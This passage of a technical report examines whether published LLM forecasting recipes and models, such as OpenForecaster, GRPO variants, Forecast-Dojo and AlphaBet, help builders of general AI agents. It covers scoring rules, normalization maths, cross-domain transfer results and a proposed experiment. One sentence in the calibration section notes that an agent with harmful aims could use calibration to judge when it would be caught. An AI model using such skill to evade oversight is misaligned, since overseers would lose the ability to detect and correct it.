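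Some of the improvement may come from stating probabilities better rather than knowing more about the world. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that helps separate the two. Working with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the team trained GPT-OSS-120B with five scoring rules, all of which give the best expected score for reporting the true probability. With the Brier score as the reward, calibration error fell by about half, from 0.110 to 0.057. The model's ability to rank events that happened above events that didn't rose only from 0.725 to 0.751, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

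This slightly favors publishing forecasting models if, as Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument implies, better calibration is safer to publish than greater general accuracy. But the ranking also improved, and a statistical breakdown of the errors suggests that the model drew more useful information from the articles. The balance also depended on the reward, with the log score giving better calibration but a smaller gain in ranking. Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

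The two projects differ more in what they released than in how they trained their models. *OpenForecaster* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2026) lists code for generating questions, collecting prediction-market data and training, and both the code and the weights are under the permissive MIT License. *Future-as-Label* was released without the system that generated its questions. The paper describes that system as publicly available, but only in the sense that anyone can become a customer.

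Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight Data* describes a service that builds datasets for customers. They choose public sources, such as news and company filings, or upload their own emails, support tickets and transcripts. The service writes questions about what happened next, finds the answers further on in the same records and returns a dataset with citations. The later paper calls the software proprietary. Lightning Rod Labs' *The Future is the Label* calls the method itself proprietary, and also announces newer forecasting models and $1.6 million in grants, part of which will support a platform that turns messy data into reinforcement learning environments.

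This partial release withholds the pipeline from the public, but not necessarily from agent builders, who can pay to use it. They may get less from a service than from code they can change, and the company can refuse a customer, which the makers of OpenForecaster can no longer do. But a toolmaker who worries about helping agents can't assume that a commercial pipeline helps agents less than a published one, because that depends on who the customers are.

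### Which parts would serve other tasks

Some parts of these releases are useful mainly for forecasting. The OpenForecaster model outputs a short answer and a probability, and its training included no tool use. About two-thirds of its training questions have the name of a person or place as the answer. The archive of news extracts is also of little use for building an agent that repairs software.

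The question pipeline also works on other kinds of records in which later entries reveal the outcome of earlier events. Lightning Rod Labs has used its version on hospital notes to predict clinical events, and on company filings to predict business risks. An agent builder could similarly use the history of a software project to ask whether a proposed change would later cause a fault. The builder would have to drop the news-specific prompts, but would still hide everything after a certain date, write questions, find the outcomes and remove the leaks, in that order.

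The reward is even more general, because it needs only an answer that can be checked. Damani and colleagues used S′ on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy was almost the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents their reward as a drop-in replacement for the right-or-wrong reward. A coding agent trained this way could report that its fix has a 10% chance of working, and the software running it could then try something else or ask a person.

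Training without division applies just as widely, to any task where a good decision can still turn out badly. Using a small model to match answers also applies just as widely.

However, most of these general parts came from earlier work. Damani and colleagues had published S′ five months earlier, along with code and models. Liu and colleagues had already removed the division from GRPO, and the training code uses VeRL, an existing public package. OpenForecaster's main additions were the accuracy term, which takes one line of code, and the tested pipeline for turning news into questions. The pipeline would take an outsider longer to rebuild. It would also need more changes than the other parts before an agent builder could use it for anything other than forecasting.

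## How agent builders have reused published training recipes

Agent builders adopted GRPO, a training method from a specialized fine-tune, in little more than a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the method in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on training a mathematics model. By March 2025, other teams were using it to train models that search for information before answering. Recipes for training forecasting models are newer, and the only agents known to use them also make forecasts.

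### From mathematics to search agents

A search agent can pause its reasoning to look something up, several times if necessary. *ReSearch* (2025) trains a model to do this with GRPO, without any worked examples to imitate. GRPO reinforces everything the model writes in a successful attempt, so useful queries become more likely along with useful reasoning.

The model in *Search-R1* (2025), published the same month, also alternates between searching and reasoning. Two models improved by an average of 41% and 20% over standard methods of supplying retrieved documents. Others soon adapted the approach. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists several projects that extended it to images. The survey also describes OPERA, which uses a variant of GRPO to train a planner, an agent that answers from documents and an agent that rewrites queries.

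The mathematics paper may deserve less credit for agent builders' use of GRPO than its early date suggests. *Search-R1* describes its method as an extension of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of DeepSeek's January 2025 reasoning models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* credits DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing GRPO. Search agents appeared two months after R1 and thirteen months after the mathematics paper. Without the mathematics paper, most agent builders would probably have learned about GRPO from R1 at about the time they actually started using it.

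It's hard to say how many agents are now trained with GRPO, because papers describe its popularity without giving numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) calls it "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". *MetaResearcher* (2026) calls it a "cornerstone" and lists variants designed for agents, including one that beat ordinary GRPO by more than 12% on simulated household tasks. According to *KnowGPO* (2026), early search agents showed that methods like GRPO work over many rounds of tool use. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that write research reports, names GRPO and the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as the main algorithms for training them.

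Search agents probably did not depend on the publication of GRPO. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compares GRPO with PPO and REINFORCE, a much older and simpler method, in the Search-R1 setup. Training with GRPO often collapsed, while training with the other two was stable. REINFORCE produced the most accurate agent, which also searched the least. GRPO might do better in other setups.

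GRPO appeals to agent builders mainly because it makes training cheaper. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) puts its memory saving over PPO at about 40%, which matters most to builders with few chips. Publishing GRPO has therefore probably helped mostly by making training cheaper for small teams, rather than by enabling agents that nobody could otherwise have trained.

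The spread of GRPO also shows that others may need only a small part of a release to reuse its method. Agent builders needed only the equation and explanation in DeepSeek's paper, so withholding the weights and data for its mathematics model would not have prevented GRPO from spreading.

### Environments for forecasting agents

OpenForecaster's makers supply news extracts with each question, but a forecasting agent has to find its own evidence. Training the agent requires an environment with a search tool that can't reveal the outcome. Two teams published such environments in 2026.

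*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Every day, the system turns information from 72 websites into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a certain date, and keeps 500 of them. The agent must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The software stores each attempt and looks up the outcomes the next evening. It discards the questions that still have no retrievable answer, about 36% of them, then computes rewards for the rest and updates the weights with GRPO.

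Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models, with three to eight billion parameters, on two Nvidia A100 chips. The models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over eight days of training. They also got better at multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no ones. Some beat GPT-5.4 with web search on certain days. But all the tests involved forecasting. The agents could look up prices on prediction markets, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to find other people's forecasts.

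In *FutureWorld*, Han and colleagues credit their reward, the negative of the usual Brier score, to two earlier forecasting projects, including the fine-tune in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*. But the meteorologist Glenn Brier published the score in 1950, so they could easily have found it elsewhere. They don't cite OpenForecaster. Their training software is a modified version of verl-tool, a public package for training agents that use tools, so here the forecasters borrowed from agent builders.

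The modification could be useful to agent builders outside forecasting, because it lets training continue when the reward for an attempt arrives a day later. An agent that writes sales emails, for example, may not get a reply until the next day. A builder could keep the part that stores attempts and fills in rewards, and replace the questions and the scoring rule.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and uses past events. Its environment contains 1,568 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and 18.8 million dated news articles. The agent forecasts each event on several dates before the outcome is known. On each date, it can search the archive, read articles and run Python code, but the search tool excludes anything dated later. Since the environment already contains the outcomes, it can score forecasts immediately, and builders can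 test different agents under the same conditions. Ye and colleagues released the code and data.

They used the environment to train an agent by supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. A model with 235 billion parameters worked through the training questions, and a model with 30 billion learned to imitate its research sessions. On 230 later events, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%, and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749. Its average number of tool calls per forecast rose from 1.4 to 3.7.

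These Brier scores sum the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they range from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771. The smaller model did worse than this uninformed guessing before training and only slightly better afterwards. Learning to do more research could help an agent with other work, but Ye and colleagues tested only forecasting.

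A builder who only wants good forecasts can get better ones from a frontier API. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.554 with the same tools and no training in this environment, while the market's probabilities scored 0.498. Price is a stronger reason to train an open-weight model. Ye and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 in API fees per forecast, or $58,500 for 10,000 forecasts. This also suggests that a frontier company could lose considerable revenue if a toolmaker with many users switched to its own model.

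### Training an agent to research its forecasts

*AlphaBet*, published in October 2026, describes an agent trained in Forecast-Dojo with reinforcement learning. It shows how a team that knew OpenForecaster well built an agent. It isn't evidence that outside agent builders wanted the environment, because several researchers from Georgia Tech and Amazon worked on both AlphaBet and Forecast-Dojo.

The team started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. They trained it on 3,965 forecasting tasks, made by posing each of 1,028 events at three to ten dates. In each round of training, the model made 16 attempts at a task, each with its own searches, reading and calculations. The reward was the negative Brier score, with penalties for malformed answers and calls to nonexistent tools. GRPO then compared the 16 rewards without dividing by their standard deviation. The update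 covered everything the model had written, including its search queries, but not the text that the tools returned.

A full run took 62 hours on 136 Nvidia H200 chips, or about 8,400 chip-hours. That is more than eight times as many chip-hours as OpenForecaster's final run used, and the chips were newer. A builder who reuses a published recipe still has to pay for a run like this.

The team tested the agent on the same 230 later events from Forecast-Dojo and on 343 questions from FutureX. They also trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's recipe for comparison.

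| Training given to GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasting training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| OpenForecaster's recipe | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| Agent training, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| Agent training, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |

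On Forecast-Dojo, the full method brought the agent about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, which scored 50.0% and 0.624 with the same tools. About 40% of the improvement in the Brier score came from training at several dates instead of one, which OpenForecaster's recipe doesn't do.

To find out what the agent had learned, the team saved the articles that it and the untrained model had found, then gave each set to several models that couldn't search. Every model forecast slightly better with the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016 on the Brier score. When both used the same articles, the trained agent beat the untrained model by about 0.06. Most of the measured gain therefore came from improvement in turning evidence into probabilities. The smaller gain in finding evidence is more likely to interest someone building a different kind of research agent,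 because the articles helped other models too.

The comparison with OpenForecaster's recipe comes close to directly testing premise 2, that published parts improve agents. It used the same base model with and without the recipe, in the same scaffolding, on tasks that require tools. The recipe slightly raised accuracy on both benchmarks but improved the Brier score only on FutureX. All these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

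The model trained with OpenForecaster's recipe also researched less, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. *AlphaBet* plausibly attributes this to the recipe, which trains a model on fixed extracts and never rewards it for searching. An agent builder who used the recipe unchanged could get an agent that gathers less evidence.

The scoring on Forecast-Dojo may have understated what the recipe can do. OpenForecaster gives a probability for only one answer, so the team had to spread the rest evenly over the other options. If there are eight options and the model gives one of them 30%, the other seven get 10% each, even if the model would have rated one of them well above the rest. This conversion can worsen the Brier score even if the model's forecasting ability hasn't changed, but it doesn't explain why the model made fewer tool calls.

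### How dividing by the standard deviation shifts a forecast

*AlphaBet* cites both OpenForecaster and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* for leaving out the division by the standard deviation (normalization). Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that this division can make a model overconfident about yes-or-no events. *AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes and works out which probabilities the division encourages a model to report.

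Suppose outcome k has a true probability q(k), given the articles a model has read. The model makes a group of forecasts, and if outcome k happens, their scores have a standard deviation σ(k). σ(k) measures how much the scores differ, not how uncertain the event is.

GRPO's original version divides the advantages by σ(k), so the update after outcome k is 1/σ(k) times its normal size. Outcome k also happens with probability q(k). Averaged over all the possible outcomes, its influence on training is therefore proportional to q(k)/σ(k) instead of q(k). The model learns as if the outcomes had these probabilities:

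target(k) = [q(k)/σ(k)] / [sum of q(j)/σ(j) over all outcomes j]

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the Brier score as the reward, training therefore pushes the model toward this target instead of the true probabilities.

If two outcomes have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the standard deviations of their scores are 0.1 and 0.3, the likelier outcome gets a weight of 0.7/0.1 = 7 and the other gets 0.3/0.3 = 1. The target for the likelier outcome is then 7/(7 + 1) = 0.875, so training encourages the model to output 87.5% when the right answer is 70%.

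The ratio between these standard deviations is realistic. When forecasts cluster closely around a probability p, the Brier scores vary about p/(1 − p) times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. For forecasts near 75%, the ratio is three to one, as in the example. If the forecasts move up to 87.5%, the ratio becomes seven to one and the target rises to about 94%. The target keeps rising as the forecasts approach it, which helps explain how a modest distortion can turn into extreme overconfidence.

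Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the target if the standard deviation is the same for all outcomes. With more than two outcomes, the division can also make a forecast too cautious or move probability from one outcome to another. GRPO also subtracts the group's average, which is harmless here because it multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G in a group of G forecasts (15/16 for groups of 16) without changing its direction.

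The proof of the formula assumes very large groups of forecasts based on the same evidence. Real agents search separately and read different articles, so the team also trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without division by the standard deviation. After 39 training steps, the Brier score was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Some of this gap came from invalid answers, which were more common with the division, but a significant gap remained when the team compared only valid forecasts. A second pair of runs, with the log score as the reward, gave similar results.

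Accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair. The division mainly affected how confident the models were, rather than which outcome they thought most likely. The fix therefore helps builders whose agents act on stated probabilities, for example to decide how much to bet or when to ask a person for help. It helps much less when an agent only needs to pick the best option. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division may even be useful, as Bay and Yearick found when they simulated training on hard questions.

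### Citation and dependence

The *AlphaBet* paper cites OpenForecaster as earlier work, as a precedent for removing the division, and as a competitor. Only the competitor used OpenForecaster's question pipeline and reward. The agent learned from Polymarket questions and used different training software. It also didn't need OpenForecaster's accuracy term, which stops a model from answering "Unknown" to hard questions, because Forecast-Dojo lists the possible outcomes and the agent has to give each one a probability.

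The team could also have learned to remove the division without any forecasting release. Liu and colleagues had already removed it in Dr. GRPO, their revised version of the algorithm, for reasons unrelated to forecasting, and *AlphaBet* also cites their work. If OpenForecaster had stayed private, the team would have had one fewer precedent, but the agent would probably have turned out much the same.

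Levy's Oxford thesis, dated two months before OpenForecaster's release, shows that others were already doing similar work. Levy used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to forecast, and gave some of them a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia articles. The most successful version had no tool. It read short news summaries and was trained to match Polymarket prices rather than actual outcomes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to those prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did, though this measure favors a model trained on market prices. The recipe differs from OpenForecaster's in its questions and reward, but an agent builder could also have started from it.

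Researchers may also cite a recipe they disagree with. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, cite both OpenForecaster and *FutureWorld* among projects that reward models for correct predictions. They argue that such rewards arrive slowly and can reinforce bad reasoning that was right by luck, so they had another model grade the agent's research instead. Their agent, DeepForecaster, got better Brier scores than several much larger models on two benchmarks, though one had only 126 questions. This paper isn't evidence that OpenForecaster's recipe helped agents, since DeepForecaster was deliberately trained without the recipe's central feature.

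Citations can also understate reuse, because engineers can copy a reward function or a data filter into their company's software and usually don't publish anything about it. The published record is therefore better evidence that some reuse happened than of how much there was.

None of these papers reports using a forecasting recipe to train an agent for anything other than forecasting. That is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because most of them are about forecasting and would be unlikely to cover such work. It may also be too early to tell. Thirteen months passed between GRPO's publication and its use in the search agents of March 2025, and OpenForecaster had been public for only eleven months when Chai and colleagues published their paper in November 2026.

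## Whether gains from one kind of reasoning carry over to other tasks

Training a model on forecasts could make it better at other forecasts, at other kinds of reasoning such as mathematics or law, or at acting as an agent. Premise 2 of the argument against publishing depends on whether the model becomes a better agent, but most experiments have only tested how well trained models answer questions.

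There is good evidence that models improve at tasks similar to the ones they trained on. OpenForecaster got better at questions from newspapers that had supplied none of its training data. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues found the same with puzzles, using a library that generates more than 100 kinds and scores the answers automatically (*REASONING GYM*, 2025). In each of five categories, they trained a three-billion-parameter model on several kinds of puzzle and tested it on a kind they had left out. Accuracy rose in all five, by between 2 and 12 percentage points.

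### Eighteen models tested outside their own subjects

The results are much worse when the subject changes. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they were trained from. It used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what it calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

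Individual models varied widely around these averages. Six of the 18 improved outside their training subjects, while three lost more than 20 points. Eight got worse even in the subjects they were trained on. The median model lost about 2.5 points outside its training subjects, so a few extreme cases don't explain the average.

Some of the extreme cases probably have little to do with reasoning. One coding model solved 0.5% of a set of simple programming problems before training and 77% afterwards. It could presumably write short programs already, so training may mainly have taught it the format the grader expected. After training, another model scored 7% on a true-or-false test, where guessing would give about 50%.

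The 18 models also differed in their data, algorithms and settings. To remove these differences, Hu and colleagues trained one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in three separate runs. Each run used GRPO with the same settings and 40,000 problems from a single subject. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | After mathematics | After programming | After knowledge questions |
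|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval (easier programming) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

None of the three runs produced a statistically significant overall gain outside its own subject. Training on mathematics helped with programming but not with medicine or finance. Training on programming helped less with mathematics. It also made the model worse at HumanEval, although the model improved on other programming tests.

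The published models trained only on code gained an average of 15.4 points in mathematics. That average may overstate how much training on code helps with mathematics, because it includes the coding model with the suspicious 0.5% score, which also went from 11% to 80% on school mathematics.

Longer training made the models more specialized. After 100 steps of mathematics training, the small model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. But when Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

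### Does training on messy questions help with mathematics?

Hu and colleagues explain their results by how similar the reasoning is in different subjects. They had one model solve 1,470 tasks and another label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, calculating or checking. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of subjects using the Jeffreys divergence:

J = sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) over all types of step i

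Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step i in the two subjects, and J is zero if the shares are identical. J was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge questions. The low value for mathematics and programming fits the finding that they help each other.

They also found that training on knowledge questions can help with mathematics, but not the reverse. They explain this by saying that messy reasoning includes the main components of structured reasoning. The divergence can't support this explanation, because it is the same whichever subject comes first in the formula.

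The evidence for this one-way effect is thin. The paper reports an average gain of 21.4 points in mathematics for published models trained on knowledge-intensive tasks. But only two of the 18 models were trained on a specific knowledge subject, finance, and both got worse on most of the mathematics tests. The larger one, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 67.5% to 22.1% on AIME.

The controlled run gives slightly better evidence that gains carry over, but it is a single run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's score rose by 4.4 points on AIME, which has only 30 problems, and by one point or less on the other mathematics tests. The same training made the model worse at knowledge questions, so it's hard to argue that it learned a richer form of reasoning and then applied that to mathematics.

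Forecasting from news articles is closer to the knowledge questions than to mathematics, since it also requires weighing incomplete evidence. The knowledge-training results are therefore the relevant ones for a coding agent. In the controlled run, knowledge training raised the LiveCodeBench score by less than one point and lowered the HumanEval score by six. Agent builders therefore have little reason to expect a forecasting model to be better at programming.

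### Why mathematics improves so easily

Other experiments have found more transfer, especially to mathematics. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six fields, then tested them on all six. Training in other fields improved the models' results in mathematics, programming and science. Results on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output improved meaningfully only when the model trained on that kind of problem.

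Their explanation is that pre-training on a great deal of mathematics, programming and science gives the model abilities in these fields that it doesn't reliably use, and that reinforcement learning on almost anything can bring them out. They cite earlier work in which models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so better mathematics scores after forecasting training wouldn't prove that forecasting had taught the model to reason.

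This matters for agent builders because they rarely start with a model that has only been through pre-training, as Cheng, Hao and colleagues did. Further training could still bring out many abilities in those models, whereas a builder who starts with a recent reasoning model has less to gain. OpenForecaster's data showed a similar pattern, with an especially large gain in forecasting accuracy for an older Llama model that had no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning.

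The experiment may also overstate transfer. Every ten steps, the team tested the model on 13 tasks from all the fields and reported results for the version with the best average. This favors versions that happened to do well outside the field they were trained on.

The difficulty of the training problems also affects performance on other tasks. When the team trained the smaller model mainly on hard mathematics problems instead of a mixed set, its AIME score was higher (21.7% vs. 15.8%), but its HumanEval coding score was lower (73.1% vs. 82.3%). Choosing problems to get the best specialist may therefore make a model less useful for other work.

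*REASONING GYM* reports some of the largest gains across subjects. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised accuracy from 24% to 53% in algebra and from 1% to 23% in geometry. However, all these puzzles have exact answers that a program can check, which makes them more similar to one another than to political forecasts.

The gains also depended on the model. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models, each with three billion parameters, on their mathematics puzzles. On MATH, an outside benchmark, Qwen2.5 improved by 9.7 points and Llama 3.2 by 1.1.

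### How the same training can help one task and harm another

The differences between models persist at larger sizes. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. To check this, they collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before training and again after, and had a language model sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the 16 answers from before training, but some of these strategies might have appeared in a larger sample from the untrained model.

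They also built a simplified mathematical model of this process. Suppose that training on related questions favors a set of strategies S. In the limit, the model stops using every other strategy and keeps its original preferences among those in S. Its chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task is then

P(strategy is in S and works) / P(strategy is in S)

where both probabilities come from the model before training. Suppose a model facing a new task originally reasons from what it knows 50% of the time, calculates 30% of the time and looks something up 20% of the time. Training favors reasoning and calculating equally, so S contains these two.

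| Strategy that the new task requires | Chance of choosing it before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from what it knows | 50% | 50 / 80 = 62.5% |
| Calculating | 30% | 30 / 80 = 37.5% |
| Looking something up | 20% | 0% |

Real training doesn't usually eliminate a strategy, but the example shows how one run can improve performance on some tasks and reduce it on others. The example is also consistent with the drop in tool calls in *AlphaBet* after training with OpenForecaster's recipe, which never rewards looking something up.

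Supervised fine-tuning can do more damage because it reinforces only the strategies in the examples. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained both models on 40,000 worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on everything they tested outside mathematics. The smaller Qwen model, whose style was closer to the examples, still improved on some knowledge and planning tasks. A published fine-tune made this way may be a poor starting point for an agent even if it's excellent at the task it was trained for.

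### Calibration as a separate kind of transfer

A model can become better at judging how likely its answers are to be right without getting more of them right. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster without news extracts on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects). Its calibration improved on all three, although it was trained only on forecasting. This is the clearest evidence that forecasting training affects other tasks.

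They suggest using the stated probabilities to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. For example, software could show "I do not know" instead of any answer with a stated probability below 10%.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that models trained to forecast can be accurate but poorly calibrated. The researchers got better probabilities by training a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. This also worked on two GLM models. An agent builder who wants better probabilities may therefore not need a published forecasting model.

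An invented example shows what calibration could do for an agent. Suppose the agent has 100 software faults to repair. It has a 90% chance of success on 50 of them and a 30% chance on the other 50. A successful repair is worth 1 point, a failed one costs 2 because someone has to undo the damage, and passing the job to a person is worth 0. If the chance of success is p, attempting a repair is worth

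p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

so the agent should try only when p is above two-thirds. Here is what happens to three agents that are equally good at repairs but state different probabilities:

| Stated chance of success | Repairs attempted | Successes | Failures | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every job | 100 | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| 60% for every job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% for easy jobs, 30% for hard ones | 50 | 45 | 5 | 35 |

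The agent that always estimates a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, because it would succeed on 60 of the 100 jobs. Calibration keeps it from doing damage, but its estimates don't show which jobs are worth trying. The third agent's estimates do, which makes it far more useful. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment with a Brier-score reward, training halved the calibration error but improved the ranking of events only slightly. If training had the same effect on an agent, it would do more to prevent reckless attempts than to identify the jobs worth doing.

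Better calibration could therefore make an agent both safer and more capable, depending on how people use it. On a benchmark that counts only completed jobs, the overconfident agent would score 60 and the careful one 45. But a company would rather employ the careful agent and might trust it with more work. It could also spend extra time on the jobs it was unsure about, which would raise its success rate. An agent with harmful aims could use the same skill to judge when it was likely to be caught.

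The calibration tests used single questions, but an agent's job can involve many steps. A model that judges single answers well may still be overconfident about a long job, though this is an argument rather than an experimental result. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of success and one failure ruins the job, the whole job has only a 36% chance of success (0.95²⁰).

### From answering questions to acting

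A few experiments from 2026 have tested whether training on one kind of task improves agents at another. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with and without games, then tested the models on simulated household chores and online shopping, which were not part of the training. Of the four training methods, the one that combined mathematics with games and rewarded the model for individual moves did best on both tests. Because a game already requires a series of actions, this result is weaker evidence about training on single questions.

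Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, came closer to testing a tool for judgement. They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on about 115,000 examples of tasks including classifying text, judging whether one statement follows from another and answering questions. They then tested it on choices that agents have to make. Accuracy rose from 32% to 85% on a test of choosing tools, and from 62% to 84% on a test of choosing software functions. It rose only from 5% to 19% on a test of picking the right element on a web page from up to 16 candidates.

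These gains probably overstate the improvement in judgement. On the test of choosing tools, the original model scored 0% on one group of questions and 100% on another, which suggests it was giving the same kind of answer to every question. Training may mostly have taught it to use the answer format. Li and colleagues also tested individual decisions rather than whole jobs, so the model never had to recover from its own mistakes.

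Learning to predict the results of actions appears to help agents more directly. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained models on more than ten million records of agents at work. The models had to predict what the computer would show after a given command, such as an out-of-memory error. Using this task as preliminary training improved agents' scores on seven benchmarks, including software repair and web research.

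Predicting how an agent's environment will behave is a kind of forecasting. Predicting an error message teaches a model what its commands do in a way that predicting an election doesn't. The Qwen team cites a proof that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must have learned to predict its environment. The proof doesn't show that a model which predicts some part of the world well will be a good agent.

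In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also had agents make forecasts about their own work. The agents learned to predict their later actions as well as choose the next one. On a benchmark of simulated science experiments, this method needed as little as half the training data that ordinary GRPO did.

Gains from training a model to act can also carry over to reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a model trained only on simulated household chores that scored higher on mathematics and science questions than the other versions tested. But a version that learned by imitating examples lost 6.9 points on the science questions, so the gains depended on the training method.

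Researchers know little even about transfer from one agent task to another. According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most researchers test agents on tasks similar to the ones in training. Ye and colleagues and the *AlphaBet* team also tested their forecasting agents this way.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to forecast world events and then tested it on general agent tasks, so nobody can say with much confidence whether a forecasting fine-tune helps or harms agents, or by how much.

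The experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could start with a recent open-weight model that already uses tools well, since that is what an agent builder would choose, and compare four versions of it:

| Version | Extra training | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Shows how good the agent was already |
| Forecasting | OpenForecaster's questions and reward | Tests the published recipe |
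| Random | The same questions with random rewards | Shows whether any reinforcement learning would have had the same effect |
| Mathematics | The same amount of training on mathematics | Shows whether forecasting helps more than a common alternative |

All four versions should use the same scaffolding and token budget on tasks such as repairing software, using a command line and handling customer requests. The researchers should record completed tasks, tool calls and the chance of success the agent states before each task. They should then give all four the same agent training and test them again, because a builder would normally train the model further before using it, and an early advantage might disappear with that training.

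They would need many tasks, because if two versions each complete about half of 500 tasks, chance alone could move the difference between them by about six percentage points either way. With 2,000 tasks, the margin would be about three points. Repeating each kind of training three times would help separate the effect of the questions from random variation between runs. At about $2,500 a run for a model of OpenForecaster's size, those nine runs would cost about $22,500, not including the agent tests and further training.

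If the forecasting version beat the original but only matched the random version, builders could get the same benefit without forecasting data. If the forecasting version completed no more jobs than the original but gave more accurate probabilities, the benefit to agents would depend on whether builders used those probabilities.

Researchers should separately test OpenForecaster's combined reward for accuracy and stated confidence. Builders can reuse it without the forecasting questions, and it might improve agents even if training on news questions doesn't. To test it, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same agent tasks, one with this reward and one with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

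## Reusing the released weights in other models

An agent builder who downloads a fine-tune can run it unchanged or use its weights to improve another model. The builder can train the fine-tune further on agent tasks, train a different model on its answers (distillation), or add its weight changes to a related model (task arithmetic).

### Training the fine-tune further

The simplest method is to continue training the published weights on agent tasks, in the hope that the model keeps what it already learned. The drawback is that the agent inherits the size and age of the fine-tune's base model.

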